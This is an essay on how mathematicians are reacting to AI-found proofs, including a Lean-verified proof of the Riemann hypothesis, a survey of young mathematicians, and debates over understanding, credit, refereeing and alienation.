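As a teenager, Gauss guessed how quickly the primes thin out. A refined version of his guess predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, 130 more than the actual 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the error always stays small. For the primes up to a number *x*, it is less than √*x* × ln *x* ÷ 8π, or about 550 for a million. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of a function that encodes the primes, proposing that all the points where the function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

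On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. A month earlier, Tao had estimated that people and AI would prove the hypothesis together in about 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper. According to the note, a written version would be more than 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called this figure a joke, and that the real one was 60,000.

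The Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop Lean and its library, certified the proof the next day and described their checks in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had checked. Dozens of people ran Alpöge's code without errors, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted every step. The communities had "full confidence" in the result, although no one had read the proof.

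On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Someone reading one line a minute for forty hours a week would need about 136 years to read the original and 32 weeks to read the new version. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the short version also passed every check, including those by six different kernels.

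Knowing that each line follows from earlier ones does not explain why the theorem is true. Rubinstein had meanwhile started a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems, and by 22 November it was 265 pages long. It derives the hypothesis from one central inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen assumptions stated in ordinary number theory. The guide does not prove any of the thirteen outright, and readers still have to rely on the Lean code for some steps. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

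The style of the Riemann proof may be an obstacle for mathematicians, as well as its length. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared which earlier results AI systems and people relied on to prove the propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Proofs from different AI runs resembled one another almost twice as closely as they resembled the human proofs, and the AI and human versions were more likely to differ where the proofs were complex. Euclid's geometry is very different from modern number theory, so this is only weak evidence that mathematicians will find the Riemann proof unfamiliar.

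Mathematicians are trying to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Hundreds of people crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Institute has called the result historic but has not paid the $1 million prize. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) explains that a computer check does not satisfy the prize rules, which require mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it.

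### What a theorem did for a mathematician

For most of the history of mathematics, a person who proved a hard theorem nearly always understood something new. Universities came to rely on this when hiring. If they appointed whoever had proved the hardest theorems, they could be fairly sure of getting the people with the best ideas, even if nobody on the committee could judge those ideas.

Bessis, who left research to found a machine-learning company, made his name by solving a well-known problem about spaces that arise from certain kinds of symmetry. He thinks his better work was a pair of definitions in an unfinished paper that he never submitted to a journal. He says one of those definitions made the solution possible, but other mathematicians rewarded him for the theorem. He compares solving a big conjecture to a "cryptographic proof" that the solver has had a new idea, because others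 can verify the theorem without first agreeing that the idea is good.

Tao calls the new situation "proof abundance" because correct proofs are now plentiful and easy to produce, after centuries of scarcity. He expects trouble because the stages that follow a proof will not speed up equally. After somebody finds a proof, people have to verify it, explain it clearly, absorb it into their own work, and eventually rewrite it for textbooks in its most natural form. AI has often made finding and verifying proofs much faster, but it has had mixed success at explaining them. Tao thinks rewriting proofs for textbooks will remain the slowest stage, because mathematicians must broadly agree on which version is best.

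If an AI can prove a publishable theorem for a few hundred dollars, hiring committees can no longer reliably identify people with good ideas from a list of their theorems. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), one young mathematician admits to a couple of papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs an AI had found: "they are good for my CV, but I am not proud of them". Another fears that job competitions will favour whoever can afford the best models. Committees can still interview candidates or ask them to explain their work at a blackboard, but that takes longer than reading a list of publications.

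**Credit.** Mathematicians give most of the credit for a theorem to whoever proves it first. This encouraged people to announce results quickly, but they could still talk fairly freely about unfinished work because few listeners could finish it before they did. One respondent's research group showed a visiting student a problem that they had agreed to solve mostly without AI, and the student later sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof. In November, an Italian mathematician who had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for almost 12 years hurriedly posted his unfinished manuscript when Alpöge's proof came out. Mathematicians who fear losing credit this way will probably say less about their work, and the field depends on open discussion in seminars and conversation.

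Supervisors usually give a new student a fairly easy problem that nobody has bothered to solve. One respondent's first paper began when an older student needed some simple, tedious calculations. The respondent learned a great deal from doing them and gained a mentor for the rest of the degree. An AI could now do the calculations in an afternoon, so the older student would have less reason to ask a new student for help. A supervisor can still set such a problem as an exercise, but the student may no longer get a publication out of it. Young illustrators and programmers are losing beginners' jobs to AI in a similar way.

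Famous unsolved problems showed mathematicians where their ideas were inadequate, and the eventual solutions usually contained methods that others could use elsewhere. Litt found that the people who answered the First Proof questions often invented useful new concepts and terms, while the models "usually just plow ahead". If that continues, the number of solved problems will become a poor guide to how much mathematicians have learned. The Riemann proof may turn out differently, since the people who certified it expect it to contain new ideas, but nobody can confirm this until someone extracts them.

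### Pressure on journals

Mathematical journals send each paper to one or more referees, who check it without pay. Suppose the referees in one field can handle 1,000 papers a year and authors submit 1,000. If AI doubles the submissions and the referees keep working at the same rate, the backlog will grow by 1,000 papers a year. After five years, a new paper will wait five years for a decision.

Tao predicts that AI-generated papers will overwhelm refereeing unless journals change how they work, but he gives no figures for submissions. The online collection of Erdős's problems already has dozens of AI-generated solutions. For many, no expert has volunteered to check them, and some submitters say they are not qualified to check their own. Reading OpenAI's 722 papers would take one person about 14 years at a paper a week, and nobody is an expert in all the fields they cover.

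AI can also reduce the time referees spend looking for mistakes. Taylor provides instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to check a paper in Lean before submitting it. Referees would still have to judge whether the theorem was interesting and whether the paper explained it properly, and AI-written papers can make that harder. Tao complains that these papers often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new ones. The Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations that mathematicians published in June, asks authors to disclose their use of AI, partly for the sake of reviewers.

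### The survey of early-career mathematicians

Anna Brandenberger, Hanna Mularczyk and Dora Woodruff, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to hear from people who did not yet have secure jobs. They first surveyed their own department, then opened a longer questionnaire to others from 17 September to 8 October. Colleagues forwarded it to departmental mailing lists, and it spread through conference group chats. Of the 268 people who replied, about 85 per cent were graduate students and the rest were postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts). They came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States.

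Almost 70 per cent of the young mathematicians surveyed said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3 per cent expected AI to make it harder to get an academic post. DeepTech reports that more than three-quarters felt less motivated to do research, and that more than half of those who used AI in their research did not enjoy using it. Of the 181 people who answered a question about subscriptions, 62 per cent paid at least part of the cost themselves. About 17 per cent of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT.

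These figures probably overstate the gloom among young mathematicians, since people with strong feelings about AI had more reason to reply. Brandenberger and her colleagues call the survey an "informal temperature check" and warn that their own opinions may have influenced the questions. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 95 to 90 per cent also counts the same towards the 70 per cent as someone who had decided to leave. One respondent expected AI to force them out eventually but planned to ignore this and carry on for now.

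However, almost all the replies came before OpenAI released its 722 papers, and all came before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A survey in December might well have found more people thinking of leaving.

The survey recorded what people expected, and it is too early to know how many will leave or how many posts universities will cut. One respondent imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use for a professor and a $40,000 grant for a postdoc. Another thought it equally likely that universities would need more mathematicians to keep up with the AI. The respondents have so far reported losing motivation and confidence more than losing work, unlike the young programmers in the payroll records.

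### Mathematicians and AI companies

Some mathematicians now work for the companies that build the models. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge was a junior fellow at Harvard before he joined Anthropic. According to Anthropic, when Claude produced a new result about Riemann's function in August, Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, checked it and worked out how it related to earlier research. Others have stayed in research and use the models as assistants. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, uses AI to speed up routine work and checks the output himself.

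Companies can offer mathematicians powerful AI systems as well as a salary. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with an unreleased model and more computing than a mathematics department could afford. A mathematician who wants to use such a system may have to work for its owner or collaborate with it. In the survey, unequal access to computing was one of the few worries that respondents shared whether they liked AI or not.

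Buzzard, who welcomes the technology, was leading an effort to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when Anthropic completed its own first. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he congratulated the company and explained that its model had followed a 1995 account of the proof, while he had been formalising a more modern one.

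## Whether machine-made proofs alienate mathematicians

Many mathematicians reacted less calmly than Buzzard to the machines' results. Thousands of people signed two public statements in 2026, one three months before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof and the other three days after.

The earlier one, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), was published on 2 June. It grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, where about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists discussed the mechanisation of research. A working group of sixteen then spent eight months writing the text. The International Mathematical Union, which awards the Fields Medal, endorsed it, and 2,616 people had signed by 19 June.

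The working group listed what it thought mathematicians should preserve. A proof should make its conclusion certain and explain why it is true. Results should have named authors who answer for them. Anyone should be able to check an argument without private knowledge or equipment. Mathematicians should judge work by shared standards and decide for themselves what to study. The group thought AI threatened all of this. For example, models trained on published papers often return results without crediting the people behind them, and companies announce theorems in press releases before anyone can evaluate them. The group also complained of plausible but wrong proofs, which have since become less of a problem, at least where a computer has checked the proof and the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

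Twenty-five Fields medallists signed the later statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Tao posted on his blog on 11 September. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but feared that companies would harm mathematics by using those problems to test their products. More than 7,200 people had signed within five days, according to *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) on Proofs and Prompts, a website where mathematicians write about AI.

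### Whether understanding is the product

The medallists called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding something new. They said mathematicians normally spend years explaining and absorbing a solution, and some of its ideas become tools that everybody uses decades or centuries later. If a company moves on to the next problem as soon as it has a solution, most of this may never happen.

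The American geometer William Thurston had made much the same case in his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics", writing that "what we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas 2026). He drew on his work in the 1970s on foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers, like the pages of a book. He proved so many theorems so quickly that other mathematicians left the field and advised students to avoid it, although he thought plenty of good questions remained. He had assumed that his colleagues wanted answers, but came to think that they wanted to understand the subject themselves and get credit for their own theorems. In his next field he put much more effort into explaining the ideas behind his results.

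Thurston's essay was a reply to two mathematicians, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised him for announcing a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces without publishing a complete proof. They thought this could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration" for others. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) use the dispute to distinguish logical proofs, which a machine can check, from intelligible proofs, which people can grasp, discuss and use. Until recently a proof was usually both, but the Riemann proof is logical and, so far, barely intelligible.

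Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, agreed that mathematics was in a crisis but did not sign the letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he places mathematicians on a spectrum from those who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who mainly want to understand, and value problems because working on them helps. Gowers did not want to tell a large share of his colleagues, or himself, that they had the wrong temperament.

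He did agree that people learn a great deal from problems they fail to solve. When he was about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began with the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125. The gaps between them are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between those are always 6. He had rediscovered the method behind de Prony's tables. It did not lead him to a proof, but he understood the subject much better when his teachers later covered it than he otherwise would have.

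Gowers is persuasive about what mathematicians want, but his reply offers them little comfort. Once a machine has proved a theorem, mathematicians can still understand why it is true, but they can no longer be the first to prove it.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to algebra, then to numerical methods and computer-assisted proofs. They also routinely use theorems whose proofs they have never fully understood. He compares famous conjectures to finding a ship's longitude, a problem that once attracted great scientists and large prizes. Nobody regrets that satellites now solve it for anyone with a phone.

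History partly supports him. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used 1,200 hours of computing to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The British mathematician Frank Bonsall objected that nobody could personally understand a proof if part of it was "hidden away in a box". Mathematicians nevertheless came to accept the theorem. The comparison with longitude is weaker, because sailors wanted only the answer, and the dispute is over whether mathematicians want more than that.

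In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, gives a more detailed account of how understanding might change. He compares his own solution to a competition problem with that of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. The problem is to find every pair *a* and *b* for which the largest number that divides both *aⁿ* + *b* and *bⁿ* + *a* eventually stops changing as *n* grows. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, for example, the two numbers are 3 and 2*ⁿ* + 1, and their largest common divisor alternates between 3 and 1 for ever. The only pair that works is 1 and 1.

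Venkatesh replaced whole numbers with their remainders after division by a prime, as number theorists usually do. People can add, subtract, multiply and divide these remainders much as they do ordinary numbers, so they have little new to learn. AlphaProof used remainders after division by *ab* + 1, which usually isn't prime, so division doesn't always work. Venkatesh finds that mentally taxing, but there is no particular reason it should be difficult for a computer. He concludes that mathematicians' favourite concepts partly reflect the limits of human memory and attention.

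Mathematicians may therefore use machines where they would once have developed new concepts. In one of his papers, Venkatesh built an elaborate theory to determine whether a single number was positive or negative. He likes the theory, but says he would not have made the effort if a machine could have found the answer. He thinks mathematicians may rewrite their language so thoroughly that today's mathematicians and those of the near future could hardly understand one another. Similar rewritings happened several times in twentieth-century algebra, so he does not treat this as the end of mathematics. But even if AI learns to explain its proofs perfectly, people could still lose ideas because they would have less need to invent them.

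Other critics say the medallists describe a profession that never existed. Zibrowius (2026), in *Disgusted by AI?*, calls the idea that mathematicians chiefly valued shared understanding a "feel-good fairy-tale". He argues that they have always cared most about who reached a result first, and that AI companies have merely taken this to an extreme. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but points out that universities have long judged people by their lists of papers. He finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very good at what universities reward.

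Both are right about the rewards, as Bessis found. But this is compatible with the medallists' argument, because theorems were a reasonable proxy for understanding until machines began to prove them. Few people have more influence than the medallists over how mathematicians judge one another, and Doğan's stronger complaint is that they missed the chance to call on universities to change their rewards.

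### The conversation between generations

Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, cried while talking to a reporter about AI. The journalist Derek Thompson asked him why in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (2026), and Strogatz talked about Archimedes, who wrote to a colleague more than two thousand years ago that "there will be no lack of discoverers" to add to his theorems. Strogatz feels that the letter is addressed to people like him, who can take up problems that Archimedes had to leave. Thompson describes science as both a craft and a conversation, and thinks OpenAI's hundreds of proofs advanced the craft but interrupted the conversation.

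The medallists wrote similarly of a "human transmission chain" between mathematicians. In 2020 one of them, Peter Scholze of Bonn, asked volunteers to write a formal proof of one of his theorems because he was not quite sure of his own argument. He said afterwards that the project had shown him what made the proof work. The volunteers had to understand each step to write it in Lean, and they kept asking him questions. If an AI writes the formal proof by itself, nobody has the same reason to ask such questions.

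Hugo Duminil-Copin, who also signed, works on percolation, the study of how fluids or connections spread through random networks. After the October release he said of OpenAI, "They have annihilated my field of research." The company's list of solved problems included every major open problem he had mentioned in public during his career.

Frank Calegari, a number theorist at Chicago, replies in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (2026) that mathematics has not been hollowed out. OpenAI's papers barely touched the central problems of his area, and he argues that solving them all would no more have finished number theory than the periodic table finished chemistry. Famous problems mark the limits of mathematicians' current understanding, and solving them lets people explore further.

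Calegari acknowledges that his own example gives the mourners some support. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a plan for classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, and in 1983 he announced that the classification was complete. One case turned out to be missing, and two mathematicians took another two decades to prove it. By then most others had lost interest in the subject, though good questions remained, such as why the Monster, the largest of the exceptional groups, exists at all. Mathematicians had lost interest in foliations in much the same way when Thurston was proving his theorems.

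In both cases people left the field even though interesting questions remained. A machine could have this effect on many fields at once. Calegari therefore wants universities to hire people who return to subjects that seem finished and find what is left. This is a sensible remedy, but a young mathematician who relied on it before universities adopted it would be taking a risk.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who has also worked for OpenAI, points out in *Math after AI* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that mathematicians have not always prized theorems. In sixteenth-century Italy they won jobs by solving equations in public duels, so they kept their best formulas secret. Euclid and al-Khwarizmi are famous largely because they organised what other people had found. Courts, academies and universities paid for mathematics at different times, but mathematicians always wrote to one another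 and valued one another's opinions.

Barak's history gives good reason to think that some kind of mathematical community will survive. It is less reassuring about today's mathematicians, who trained for the activity that is losing its value. When mathematicians stopped holding duels, they could also move on to work that no machine could do. Barak warns against relying on that this time, since he expects AI to pose problems, build theories and write good explanations too.

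### Proofs that nobody has explained

Programmers use the phrase "technical debt" for the extra work that a shortcut creates later. Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, applies it to proofs in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026). He regards a list of open problems as an invitation to other people. Those who accept it benefit from the community's guidance, and in return they help others understand the solution and suggest new problems.

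Cohn spent years on the question of how tightly spheres can fit together in eight dimensions, but Maryna Viazovska solved it first, in 2016, and later won a Fields Medal for it. Her method was so clear that within about a week she, Cohn and three others had used it to settle the same question in 24 dimensions. He considers her success an obvious gain for everyone, himself included.

AI systems, by contrast, often produce what Cohn calls "math slop," solutions full of long calculations and unnecessary complications. Such a proof may be correct and contain important new ideas, but someone has to extract them. Human proofs often start out like this too, but mathematicians usually tidy them up before publishing. Cohn thinks an impenetrable solution is barely progress. His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's very long published argument for the abc conjecture, a famous statement about adding whole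 numbers. Cohn writes that even if the argument is valid, it has had little influence because other mathematicians have been unable to understand it fully.

Nguyen would probably answer that mathematicians don't have to make up the missing understanding, because once Lean has accepted a theorem, they can use it in other proofs without knowing why it is true. Cohn doubts that they can get very far this way, because people who lack understanding tend to ask the wrong question. An aircraft engineer who hears that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, for example, still needs to know what kind of flow causes this before she can tell whether it matters for a wing. The gap in understanding may also grow if AI systems build new proofs on older ones that no one has explained, since a person who wants to understand the tenth may first have to work through nine others. Naur made a similar point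 about programs that remain after the team that understood them has gone.

Some mathematicians see this work as an opportunity. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect mathematicians to interpret what AI finds, connect results from different fields, and repair mistakes in older papers. They want mathematics to give up its "ownership culture", in which people build careers on being first, and to value judgement and explanation more. Universities would then rely less on publication lists and more on talks, discussions and oral examinations. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry made similar recommendations, and also called for well-organised online collections of results and for subject experts to guide the libraries of formal proofs.

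Calegari mentions a precedent for this kind of work. After the 1983 announcement, Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began rewriting the proof about finite simple groups, which other people had published across thousands of journal pages. Their series of books was still unfinished forty years later. Calegari admits that such work would be fairly thankless if it were all mathematicians had left.

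Cohn explains why checking and improving machine-made proofs might be thankless. Checking a messy proof is unpleasant, and mathematicians get little credit for improving someone else's discovery, even if they understand it better than the discoverer did. He expects the lack of credit to ease as attitudes change, but the unpleasantness may be harder to fix. Illustrators who redraw a client's AI picture and translators who correct machine drafts also do skilled work, and many of them like it less than what they did before.

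Jeremy Avigad, a mathematician and philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, advises his colleagues in *The Future of Mathematics* (2026) to use AI to attack harder problems and to think "bigger thoughts". His example is Riemann's 1854 lecture on the foundations of geometry, which introduced a new way of describing curved spaces of any dimension. Einstein later built general relativity on it. Developers train AI systems by rewarding them when an attempt succeeds, and Avigad argues that no such scheme could have rewarded Riemann, because the benefits of his work took decades to appear.

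Avigad also wrote that AI solutions so far had combined existing techniques and contained no really new ideas. His essay appeared on 5 October, the day before OpenAI released its 722 papers, in which Calegari found "some tremendous ideas". The argument about rewards is still somewhat persuasive, since it concerns what people can measure more than what machines can do. But very few mathematicians have had an idea as big as Riemann's, and most of the others also need work to do.

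### Who decides what to study

The Leiden group's final worry was about control. AI companies like mathematics because a computer can check a formal proof without human help, which gives them an almost unlimited supply of exercises for training their models. The group feared that mathematicians would start choosing questions because they suited the machines, even though experts might consider other questions deeper. It added that universities are short of money, so researchers who work with companies often have to accept the companies' terms.

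Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia who helped to write the Declaration, put this in Marx's language in Boston Review, describing mathematics as one of the last examples of "unalienated labor". The Belgian mathematician Pierre Deligne chose his career when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing". Mathematicians also share their results freely, which Harris calls a gift economy. He wrote that readers should take the Declaration's references to the autonomy of mathematics to mean unalienated labour.

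For contrast, Harris described an email that the company Handshake AI sent to his department in January. It offered senior researchers $185 to $400 an hour to spend about ten hours a week training an AI model to summarise scientific papers. Harris called the work a textbook case of alienated labour, because everything the mathematicians produced would belong to a client whose name they would presumably never learn. People who label images for AI companies have earned less than $2 an hour. Harris argues that a professor who took the job would earn a hundred times as much but have the same relation to the product.

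Harris doubted that the companies cared about mathematics for its own sake. He argued that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have no commercial use, because computers had already tested it far more thoroughly than engineers test the physical theories they rely on. He thought the companies wanted attention and progress towards machines that can reason about anything. In June he said many colleagues dreaded a million-line proof that no one could understand. Five months later, the first version of Alpöge's proof had about 17 million lines.

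Prominent mathematicians have moved closer to AI companies. In July, on the day he received his Fields Medal, Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI that he was trying to use the publicity to draw others into the same work (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). In August he helped to organise a meeting at which OpenAI asked about 40 mathematicians to discuss the future of their field. He said there was no consensus about what the community wanted, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In September Ken Ono, who had left academia for the company Axiom, told about 150 people at Berkeley that students might be entering a profession that would not exist. The audience responded with anger, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026).

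Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks such forecasts portray mathematicians as too passive. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), he argues that deciding what is valuable has always been part of their job. They could neglect it while theorems were hard to prove, because difficulty largely determined which results were valued. Outsiders accuse mathematicians of moving the goalposts when they say that proofs now matter less than understanding. Braverman answers that they have the right to do so. If someone discovered how to make gold, nobody would accuse jewellers of cheating for lowering its price.

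He is surely right that a machine cannot determine what people find interesting. Mathematicians also control whom they hire, what their journals publish and what they teach. But they do not control how much a university spends on mathematics or which problems OpenAI works on next. Even if a department values patient work on percolation, a company can publish the answers before the department's new student has learned the definitions. The Leiden group's proposed publicly funded laboratories and computers would give mathematicians more independence, but their funding could hardly match the spending of companies that put millions of dollars into a single proof.

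Doğan dismissed complaints about the companies' motives. He saw no reason anyone should have expected a large corporation to share mathematicians' goals, and noted that Tao had spent years encouraging his colleagues to use AI.

### Outsiders and the guild

Strogatz told Derek Thompson that people were deriding mathematicians as "guild protectors" who could not bear to see their guild destroyed. On this view they resemble the Yorkshire croppers, who wanted to keep their skill scarce. András Juhász of Oxford admits in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that he too fears for mathematicians' jobs, but he thinks many colleagues have confused that fear with the purpose of mathematics. He wants to protect people's ability to understand the subject, and sees no merit in leaving problems unsolved to preserve a familiar way of working.

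The best evidence for the accusation is that outsiders can now contribute. Shanmu Jin, a medical resident in China, used ChatGPT in 2026 to solve Crouzeix's conjecture, which specialists had been working on since 2004. Derek Thompson reports that several mathematicians have examined the solution and found that it works.

The conjecture concerns matrices, which are tables of numbers that act as rules for turning one list of numbers into another. Many computer simulations apply such a rule repeatedly and add up the results, so it helps to know how much this can enlarge the original list. Each matrix has an associated region of the plane, called its numerical range. Michel Crouzeix conjectured that the enlargement is never more than twice the largest value that the same calculation gives for any single number in the region. The rule that turns (*x*, *y*) into (*y*, 0) shows that no smaller factor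 would do. Its region is a disc of radius one half, so the largest value is one half, but the rule turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), which has the same length, so the enlargement is 1. By 2017 specialists had proved the statement with about 2.41 in place of 2.

Mathematicians have not always treated outsiders well. Venkatesh recalls Kurt Heegner, a German schoolteacher who in 1952 solved a problem about number systems that Gauss had posed. Heegner relied on an old textbook with an unfashionable style and some imprecise passages. Other mathematicians disregarded his proof until after his death, and recognised that it was essentially right only after finding their own proofs. If Heegner could have sent them a formal proof, they would have had much less excuse for ignoring him, because Lean checks every proof by the same rules, whoever wrote it.

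Neither statement proposes keeping outsiders away, as a guild usually tries to do. The Leiden group asks mathematicians to welcome newcomers from other disciplines and explain the profession's standards to them. Barak describes a mathematician named Weinreich who goes further, calling for "total opposition" to AI mathematics. Departments would reserve some posts for people who avoid AI and give extra weight to papers written without it. This would protect a guild. Barak asks whether such papers could cite results that other people had found with AI.

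The medallists have little income to protect, since they could find a post almost anywhere, but they have more standing to lose than anyone else in mathematics. This may well have influenced them, but it does not make them wrong about unexplained proofs, which are as little use to an outsider trying to learn the subject as to a professor. Outsiders like Jin also depend on the companies, because they can contribute only while they have access to a powerful model.

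### Whether mathematics will go the way of chess

Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes affair "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Barak finds some hope in the comparison because chess is thriving. If mathematics follows chess, people will keep doing it for pleasure, train with machines and admire the best human mathematicians.

De Toffoli and Duede accept part of this. They cite the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who distinguishes the aim of a game from the reason for playing it. The aim of Twister is to stay upright longer than everyone else, but people play it to have fun with their friends. Solving a mathematical problem can be worthwhile in the same way, even if a machine has already solved it. But they think treating all of mathematics as a game is an unnecessary retreat. The only aim in chess is to win, while mathematicians also invent concepts, connect distant subjects, ask new questions and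 teach. A machine that proves every conjecture on a list has not done these other things.

This is a good description of mathematics, but it leaves open what happens if machines learn to do the other things as well. De Toffoli and Duede think mathematics would continue even then, because people would still need to understand it and would value its beauty. In that case their position comes close to the "keep playing" view they reject, because mathematicians would be doing the work for what it gave them and their colleagues, much as chess players do.

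Mathematics also differs from chess in ways that make the precedent less comforting. A theorem needs to be proved only once, just as an old video game needs to be reconstructed only once, so a student who works out an old proof for pleasure cannot publish it. Chess professionals also have spectators and sponsors, while hardly anyone would pay to watch mathematicians work.

Parts of mathematics resemble chess, and people will probably keep doing them even when machines do them better. Teenagers still enter the International Mathematical Olympiad, although AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. People also solve puzzles on trains without caring whether a computer could do them faster. Research posts depend instead on funding and demand for teaching. Etingof and Gerovitch point out that donors gave some of the money specifically for mathematics, so universities generally cannot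 spend it on anything else. They also expect students to keep wanting human teachers, as students did when excellent lectures became free online. Mathematicians might therefore keep their salaries even after losing much of their role in discovery.

### Marx's four aspects

Harris applied the word "alienated" to paid work for AI companies. Most of the other complaints are about what happens to mathematicians in their own research, and some fit Marx's account of alienation better than others.

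The first aspect is the product. Mathematicians have always given away their theorems, which no company can own. But a company can train a model on those theorems, own the model, and charge the people who proved them to use it. This is close to Marx's idea of a product that gains power over its maker. The Leiden group wants authors to be able to refuse to let companies train models on their papers, though this would come too late for papers already used.

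The second aspect is the activity of working. Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoc in India, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026) that he can feel the difference in the papers for which he relied heavily on AI. He has always done mathematics for enjoyment, and likes discovering an idea for himself even if somebody else found it long ago. He evidently doesn't mind handing over some kinds of work, since he used ChatGPT to help draft the essay. Many early-career mathematicians in the survey did not enjoy using AI for research. Marx's workers had no choice about how they worked, whereas some mathematicians do. Etingof and Gerovitch ask their colleagues to respect people who avoid AI, whom they call "AI-vegan". A professor with a permanent post can choose to avoid AI, but a postdoc competing for jobs against people who use it may not be able to.

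The effect on human capacities is harder to judge. Cohn argues that nobody can gain a deep understanding passively, however good the teacher, which is why students have to solve problems that their teachers could solve in a minute. Students can still do this, but they may see less point in spending years on it. The economist Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, compares what the medallists fear to the loss of browsing in libraries. People who went to the shelves for one book often found a more useful one beside it. They lost this benefit when they began to search online, without deciding to give it up, and mathematicians could lose the benefits of struggling with a problem in the same way.

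Of the kinds of estrangement Marx described, the separation of people from one another fits best. Strogatz's grief, the medallists' transmission chain and the questions that Scholze's volunteers asked him all concern relations between mathematicians. But Marx blamed this estrangement on who owned the product, and mathematicians caused some of it themselves before any company took an interest, by hiding formulas before duels, ignoring Heegner and competing to be first. Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue (2026), in *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era*, suggest that if mathematicians cannot separate the worth of their work from results and displays of ability, the fault may lie in how they think about the work.

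Marx's list of complaints does not include no longer being needed. The mill hands he wrote about hated their work, but their employers could not run the mill without them. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, can still choose his theorems freely and prove them whenever he likes, but in September he wrote that he did not expect ever again to prove one "because I'm actually needed to prove it".

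## Where the comparison with the industrial revolution holds and where it fails

People who wrote about AI in 2026 often compared programmers or mathematicians with the textile workers of two centuries earlier, though for very different purposes. Aaronson's complaint that nobody needs his proofs would have made little sense to a mill hand, but a Yorkshire cropper would have understood it because machines took over his skilled work of finishing cloth.

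### Who compares them and why

In *Mathematicians and Luddites*, the blogger Alok Singh (2026) compares proofs to cloth to predict what will happen to mathematicians. When cloth became cheap, so did ready-made clothes, and deciding what to make from the cloth remained valuable. But one designer's pattern can serve thousands of customers, so design supports far fewer people than weaving did, though it pays them better. Singh expects a small group of mathematicians to do well for a while because hardly anyone else can read what the machines produce. He expects their advantage to "pop like a bubble" once AI learns to do that too.

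Singh admits that he is stretching the analogy. Its weakest point is that the weavers did not become fashion designers, and the better jobs went to other people, mostly much later.

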